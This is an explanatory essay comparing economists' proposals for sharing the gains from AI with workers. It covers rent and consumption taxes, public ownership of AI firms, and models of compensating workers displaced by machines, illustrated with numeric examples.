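### Taxing rents without taxing investment

Whether AI taxes would slow growth depends on which profits they apply to. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center and needs at least $108 million back a year later to make the investment worthwhile. The $8 million is the normal return. If the company gets $130 million, the other $22 million is rent.

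A 50% tax on ordinary profit would take $4 million of a normal return, leave the company with $104 million and stop it from building. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe a cash-flow tax that avoids this in theory. The company deducts the full $100 million at the start, which saves it $50 million in tax, so the government in effect pays half the cost. If the data center brings in $108 million, the company keeps $54 million, still an 8% return on the $50 million it put in. If the data center brings in $130 million, the company and the government each get $65 million, which in effect gives the government half the rent.

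This is harder in practice. A company that makes a loss has no tax bill to reduce, so the government would have to send it a check. It is also hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. For example, ten companies might each invest $100 million. Nine lose everything and one gets back $1.08 billion. The winner's profit of $980 million looks like an enormous rent, but the ten investments together earned only the normal 8%. If the government taxes the winner without helping the losers, the next ten companies may not invest at all. This is a serious problem for AI companies that have spent heavily and might still fail.

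Korinek and Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, agree with Stevenson about taxing rents but not about raising taxes on AI investment now. While people still do most of the consuming, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes. (Korinek, like Restrepo and Marinescu, advises Anthropic on economics, and Anthropic would presumably have to pay many of these taxes.)

| Tax | What it falls on | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
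|---|---|---|
| On AI services sold to households | Consumption | As labor income shrinks |
| On profits above the normal return | Rents | At every stage |
| On computing hardware or robots | Investment | Mainly once AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces |

Under a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys only $80 worth of goods, so the tax works like a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth. It does not discourage saving, because it takes the same share whether people spend the money now or later. Consumption taxes are known for hurting the poor, who spend most of their income, but the government can offset this by returning the revenue in equal payments. Korinek and Lockwood also mention a progressive version, which would tax each person's income minus savings at rates that rise with the amount.

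They would exempt businesses that use AI to produce other things. Marinescu's sales tax on all digital companies might not exempt them, depending on its design. She sees a slight slowdown in the spread of AI as an advantage because it gives workers more time to move.

Consumption taxes would stop working if AI systems reinvested almost everything they produced and few people consumed the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which an AI system owns all the capital. The government must then choose between taking more for people today and letting the capital grow so it can take more later. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of the AI's capital each year, which matches a common estimate of the annual rate at which people discount the future. The best rate rises to about 11% if growth is rapid and people are less willing to shift consumption between years.

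Stevenson's tax on capital is therefore easiest to defend in a future far more extreme than the present. But Korinek and Lockwood allow that it could be useful sooner, as a second choice if consumption taxes run into practical limits. If the government also cannot tell rents from normal returns, the best tax rate on the two together is higher than it would be on normal returns alone. Both conditions could easily hold in the United States, where the federal government collects little from taxes on consumption.

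### Data and profits are hard to pin down

A tax on data use requires a way to measure that use. The *Data Dividends Working Paper*, a proposal for California, recommends taxing companies according to their "data dependence." On the blog nickmvincent, a contributor to a 2021 report on data dividends explains that the report used the number of users as a stand-in, since firms with many users probably get a lot of value from their data.

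That is a reasonable guess for a social network, but it works less well for an AI company, which can train a model on billions of web pages written by people who have never used the model. Counting the data is no better, because a thousand pages of expert medical advice may be worth more than a million pages of spam. A tax on rents would capture much of the value of data without anyone measuring how much a company used. Stevenson may therefore find data more useful as a reason to pay people than as something to tax.

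Taxing rents also has a weakness, because companies can move them abroad. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country owns an American AI company's model, and the company pays the subsidiary $10 billion a year to use it, $10 billion of profit leaves the United States each year, though the engineers and customers stay where they are. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher minimum taxes on the most profitable digital companies, building on an existing international agreement. This would be harder for one country to do alone.

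A sales tax depends instead on where the customer is, and customers are less mobile than profits. But Benzell asks how the government would tax an American who appears to be in the Cayman Islands because he uses a VPN, which hides his location. Marinescu concedes that the problem of evasion needs more work but thinks a carefully designed tax could still raise a good deal of money. Most people will not disguise their location to avoid a very small tax, but more might if the tax grew large enough to support the unemployed.

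### Owning the companies instead

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for an AI sovereign wealth fund. According to the LPE Project, which publishes writing on law and political economy, the public fund would hold a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, worth an estimated $7 trillion. The companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares. If a company has 100 million shares and issues another 100 million to the fund, its existing owners keep all their shares but own only half the company.

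If the fund could pay out 4% of $7 trillion each year, every resident would get about $810. That is nearly three times what $100 billion in tax would provide, but less than half of Alaska's 2024 dividend. The fund might have to sell shares to pay residents, since companies that reinvest their profits pay shareholders little or nothing. Unlike Alaska's fund, it would depend on a single industry, so the dividend would shrink if AI companies did badly, though fewer people might then have lost their jobs to AI.

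Korinek and Lockwood like this kind of insurance because public shares would pay most when workers were losing the most income to AI. They describe governments buying the shares with tax revenue. Taking half of a company without paying for it is closer to a one-time tax on existing wealth, which they call impractical because of fears about expropriation. Such a tax cannot discourage investments already made, but anyone thinking of founding the next AI company would wonder whether the government might do it again.

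Public ownership would also give the public shareholder votes. The LPE Project counts the fund's influence over how companies behave as one of its advantages, whereas Stevenson's dividend would leave control with the current owners. Ownership also makes it harder to hide profits abroad, because a shareholder has a claim on the whole company wherever it books its income. But the fund would earn nothing from companies outside it. If Americans switched to a Chinese AI model, for example, a sales tax could still collect money from its American customers, while the fund could not.

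## How does her view compare with those of Korinek, Stiglitz and others?

The 2019 volume with Stevenson's first chapter also contains a much longer paper on the same problem by Anton Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins, and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), they call income distribution the main economic challenge that AI poses. They think economists set themselves "too easy a goal" when they say technology can make everybody better off without explaining how.

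Stevenson distinguishes between "could" and "would" out of a similar dissatisfaction, but her doubts are about politics, and she offers no formal model of compensation. Korinek and Stiglitz model how compensation could work and leave the politics for another paper, though they say in a footnote that it may be the harder question.

### Insurance that nobody could buy

Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an imaginary world in which people can insure themselves against new technology before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. Suppose two people each earn $50,000 and expect an invention to leave one with $130,000 and the other with $20,000. If they are cautious and each has an even chance of winning, both would prefer a certain $75,000, so they would agree that the winner will pay the loser $55,000. The payment would look like redistribution to someone who arrived later, even though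 both people had agreed to it in advance.

Compensating workers can be efficient, because it replaces insurance that the market failed to provide. Korinek and Stiglitz say that politicians who oppose compensation in the name of free markets misunderstand what an ideal free market would do.

No such insurance exists, for several reasons. Workers would have had to buy it before anyone expected AI, perhaps before they were born, because the premium is high once the danger is obvious. It is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented yet. The winners would have to provide the insurance, and they know more than workers do about what is coming. Inventors who had promised all their gains to the workers they insured would also have little reason to invent.

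Taxes could discourage inventors in the same way, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the effect is large for the very richest. They write that Bill Gates would probably have worked and invested about as much if he had known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

The insurance argument has an advantage over Stevenson's argument from life satisfaction because it relies only on what each person would choose before knowing her own place, rather than on adding up satisfaction across different people. It also supports more than replacing lost wages, since the loser in the example ends up $25,000 richer than she started. But nobody signed the contract, and a shareholder who took real risks may not feel bound by it.

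### When moving money is costly

Whether everyone benefits from an invention depends on how much it costs to redistribute money. If redistribution is free, any invention that raises total output can leave everyone better off, and nobody has a reason to oppose it. If the winners keep all the gains, Korinek and Stiglitz think it is rational for the losers to resist, as the Luddites resisted automation in English textile mills.

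Repaying workers only what they lost may not win their support. In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. People often refuse a small share because they think it is unfair. Korinek and Stiglitz expect workers to judge the gains from AI in a similar way.

Compensating workers may be impossible if the taxes required would shrink the economy so much that workers would still be worse off after receiving the money. Korinek and Stiglitz think this is less likely than it sounds, because governments can also change patents, competition law and public services, but they do not rule it out. Stevenson does not consider the possibility. She finds it hard to imagine productivity gains too small to compensate the losers, but even large gains would not be enough if too much were lost in redistributing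 them.

### A machine that does a worker's job

Korinek and Stiglitz describe two ways new technology increases inequality. Innovators can earn more than their inventions cost them, and inventions can change wages and the returns to capital for people who played no part in creating them. For example, a radiologist may earn less because of AI, while someone who owns land near a new data center gets richer.

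For the innovators' surplus, they suggest taxes on rents, stronger competition policy and more public research. They also argue that the public helped pay for the knowledge behind AI and should share in the proceeds. Stevenson made a similar case for her digital dividend eight years later. For lost wages, their suggestions include wage subsidies, a higher minimum wage and better pay in public services.

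They model the second channel with machines that can do anything a worker can. A simple version is

output = *K*^0.4 × (*L* + *M*)^0.6,

where *K* is traditional capital, *L* is human labor and *M* is machine labor. The table sets *K* and *L* at 1 and adds one unit of machine labor. The figures are rounded.

| | No machine labor | One unit of machine labor |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.00 | 1.52 |
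| Income of human workers | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Income of traditional capital | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 0.45 |

Output rises by 52%, but workers lose about a quarter of their income. Labor has doubled while capital has stayed the same, so an extra hour of work adds less to output and earns less. Capital is scarcer relative to labor and earns more. For a very small increase in machine labor, capital gains exactly what existing labor loses. The first 0.01 units of machine labor add about 0.006 to output, which goes to the machines' owner, and also shift about 0.0024 of income from workers to the owners of traditional capital.

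Together, the two groups of owners gain 0.66. If we ignore the cost of the machines, about 22% of that gain would restore workers' income to 0.60. Workers could still be compensated even if three-quarters of the money were lost in the transfer.

Machines cost money, however, and competing owners would keep adding them until the last one earned only what it cost. If a unit of machine labor costs 0.45, its owner makes no net gain. Only the owners of traditional capital gain, by 0.21, and compensating workers would take about 70% of that. The government could lose only about 30 cents of every dollar it collected and still compensate the workers. Stevenson's claim that society could compensate the losers is therefore much more likely to hold if AI is cheap to build and run.

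### What if land runs short?

In the long run, people can also build more traditional capital. If *K* doubles along with total labor, output doubles to 2 and workers earn 0.60 again, but their share of income falls from 60% to 30%. This resembles Restrepo's result, in which wages don't fall but the labor share shrinks.

The outcome is worse if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. The next table uses the same formula but treats *K* as a fixed amount of land.

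| Machine labor | Total output | Workers' income | Landowners' income | Tax on landowners' income that restores workers to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 24% |
| 9 | 3.98 | 0.24 | 1.59 | 23% |
| 99 | 15.85 | 0.10 | 6.34 | 8% |

Workers become much poorer in a much richer economy, but compensating them eventually becomes easier. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of land, so the government can take part of landowners' income without shrinking output. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that even technology that replaces workers can leave everyone better off, as long as governments can tax resources in fixed supply. They add that workers could suffer even if their wages held steady, because richer people might outbid them for homes near city centers.

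It is hard to find enough resources that are really fixed. The land under a data center qualifies, but not the computers inside it. Existing capital that earns an unexpected windfall is fixed in a sense, since it has already been built, but Korinek and Stiglitz admit that a government may not be able to tell it from new investment. A tax on fixed resources would also fall on landowners, including workers who own their homes, whereas Stevenson would collect from AI firms and users of data.

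### Patents and capital taxes

If the government cannot simply take money from innovators and give it to workers, Korinek and Stiglitz would combine changes to patents with a tax on capital. A longer patent encourages people to invent machines that replace workers, which raises output but lowers wages. The government then uses revenue from the capital tax to compensate workers.

In the first machine example, workers need 0.145 to recover their old income, which would take a tax of 24% on the earnings of traditional capital. If the tax led people to hold 10% less capital, wages would fall a little further and the required rate would rise to about 28%. The plan works as long as capital does not shrink too much.

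A shorter patent lets competitors use an invention sooner, which lowers prices, but it may also slow growth. Korinek and Stiglitz approximate the present value of workers' future income, starting from an output of 1, as

(1 − *i*) × [1 − (1 − *τ*) × *b*] / (*r* − *g*).

Here *i* is the share of output that goes to investment, *b* is the innovators' share of the rest, *τ* is the tax rate on innovators, *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate. Suppose there is no tax, *i* is 20%, *b* is 30%, *r* is 5% and *g* is 2%. Workers' future income is then worth 18.7 times current output. If a shorter patent cuts the innovators' share to 20% and growth falls to 1.8%, the figure rises to 20. If growth instead falls to 1.5%, the figure drops to 18.3. Even a policy designed only for workers would therefore usually leave innovators some reward.

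Patents may matter less for AI than this suggests, because a company can keep its model secret instead of patenting it. Korinek and Stiglitz also note that a company with a large network of users may stay dominant after its patents expire. In that case they would tax its monopoly profits, which is close to what Stevenson proposes.

### Should governments pay for jobs?

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if people get meaning from work, subsidizing jobs is better than giving everyone cash. They are not sure that people need jobs to find meaning, since most retired people live meaningful lives.

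A worker's enjoyment of her job is not enough on its own to justify a subsidy. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier examples likes her work enough to do it for $14 an hour. She can then undercut software that costs $15 and keep her job without a subsidy. A subsidy makes more sense if a minimum wage prevents her from accepting $14, if her employer fears that a pay cut would hurt morale, or if her family and neighbors also benefit from her having a job.

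Stevenson treats income and meaning as separate problems that may need different solutions. Besides education and training, she mentions more money for the arts and community service, which could give people something worthwhile to do whether or not they have a job. A job subsidy is meant to provide both income and meaning with one payment, but it doesn't help people who cannot work.

### Furman and Goolsbee on basic income

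Two other contributors are more skeptical about paying everyone. Furman (2019) worries in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation* that AI will resemble earlier automation. From 1975 to 2016, the pay of American workers with only a high school degree fell from over 70% of college graduates' pay to just over 50%. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work also fell, from 98% in the 1950s to 89% in 2016.

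Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, wants more of the policies that governments already had reason to adopt, including training, help finding jobs, more progressive taxes and a higher minimum wage. He opposes replacing the safety net with a universal basic income because existing programs concentrate on people who need them most. Stevenson's dividend would come from new taxes, so this objection only partly applies. The same money would still do more for poor people if rich people did not get a share.

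Austan Goolsbee, then at the University of Chicago, makes the same point in *Public Policy in an AI Economy* (2019) with a budget of $50 billion, although the payments he gives do not match that total. Divided equally, $50 billion would give $2,000 each to the 25 million poorest or sickest people, or $500 each to 100 million people. Goolsbee also expects a basic income to lead some low-paid people to stop working. He doubts that rich countries would abolish other help, because they would not turn injured people away from hospitals for having wasted their cash.

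On jobs, Goolsbee thinks speed matters most. If self-driving vehicles replaced all 3.5 million American truck, bus and taxi drivers over 15 years, about 19,000 would lose their jobs each month. In 2017, 5.1 million people in the US left or lost a job each month. If the change took two years, the figure would be about 146,000 a month, still less than 3% of monthly departures. But this comparison is too reassuring if former drivers have trouble finding new work, because the number out of work would build up. Stevenson also worries about the short run but emphasizes lost status more.

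### Sachs on the old and the young

Furman expected automation to threaten mainly low-paid work. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia, expected AI to move income from skilled workers too, to the owners of capital, in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income* (2019). Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda had already considered how this could affect different generations in *Robots* (2015). In their model, people work and save when young and live on their savings when old. Better robots raise the return on savings, but they also draw investment away from the machines that make workers productive, so wages fall.

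Suppose young people earn $100, save half and get $75 back in old age, and robots then become twice as productive. If traditional capital earns 40% of income in the part of the economy where people still work, wages fall to $63 in this model.

| | Spending when young | Spending when old |
|---|---|---|
| Before the better robots | $50 | $75 |
| People who retire just as the robots arrive | $50 | $150 |
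| Later generations, without a transfer | $31.50 | $94.50 |
| Later generations, with a transfer | $50 | $113 |

Later generations have more to spend in old age but are so much poorer when young that they are worse off overall, if they value both periods equally. To prevent this, the government taxes each retired generation $37 and gives the money to the young. The young can then save $50 again, and every generation is better off than it would have been without the robots.

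Sachs and colleagues recommend transferring money from the old to the young, while the public pensions Stevenson praises do the opposite. The two ideas are easier to reconcile outside their model, where some retired people own a great deal of capital and others own almost none. A tax on capital income could take money from the wealthier retirees without cutting the pensions of the others.

### Cowen on cheaper goods

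Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who discussed Korinek and Stiglitz's paper at the conference, thinks economists give too little attention to prices. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so AI could make many goods much cheaper. In *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen (2019) argues that cheaper goods would partly make up for lower pay. If prices fell far enough, owning some capital could replace earning a wage, and governments could provide that capital by giving everyone land, a grant at birth or shares in a public fund.

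The benefit of cheaper goods depends on what people buy. Suppose a worker's pay drops from $50,000 to $40,000, and AI lowers the price of only half of what she buys. Those prices would have to fall by 40% for her to afford the same things as before, and further if her rent went up. Korinek and Stiglitz's model already measures wages in goods, so cheaper goods cannot make up for the losses in the tables.

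Stevenson fears that governments will redistribute too little, but Cowen also worries about what would happen to democracy if they redistributed almost everything. In Brunei and Qatar, citizens receive a lot of oil and gas money and foreigners do much of the work. The people who control the resources can buy off potential opponents, and neither monarchy seems to be moving toward democracy. Cowen adds that corruption could make large-scale redistribution impractical.

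Both countries were monarchies before they were rich, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to an established democracy. A dividend the size of Alaska's also would not make Americans dependent on the government. The comparison is more worrying if wages almost disappear, which is also when people would need transfers most. Cowen agrees with Stevenson that status is harder to redistribute than cash, and he warns that jobs the government invents to keep people busy could lower their status.

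### Stiglitz on political power

These economists now agree more on the urgency of the problem than on the solution. In July 2026, Korinek helped organize the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement on the economic effects of AI. Stiglitz signed it, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) also lists Furman and Cowen among the signatories. The signatories call for new incentives and institutions, but how society should respond is less settled, according to Axios.

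By then, Stiglitz was discussing the politics that he and Korinek had mostly set aside. *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* (Gioino, 2026) reports a March interview in which he said AI could increase inequality if governments did nothing to manage it. He accused technology leaders of promoting AI while pushing for smaller government, which would weaken the help workers need to move to new jobs. He compared the danger to the Great Depression, when farms needed fewer workers but many people could not leave the countryside until the government mobilized for the Second World War.

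Stiglitz does not think AI has to replace people. He uses it like a fast team of research assistants and prefers to call it "IA," for intelligence assisting. In 2017, he and Korinek judged that AI was more likely to replace workers than to help them.

His larger fear is that "economic inequality can be reinforced into political inequality." The 2017 paper includes a brief version of this warning, that innovators could use their growing wealth to resist redistribution. This is a reason for Stevenson's doubt about whether society would share the gains, since the people who would have to pay could also gain more influence over the decision. US history does not clearly confirm the warning, because economists disagree about whether government did more to offset inequality as it grew.

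If Stiglitz is right, a tax will be harder to pass after the gains arrive, because the winners will have more money to fight it than they do now. That would strengthen Marinescu's case for creating a dividend early.
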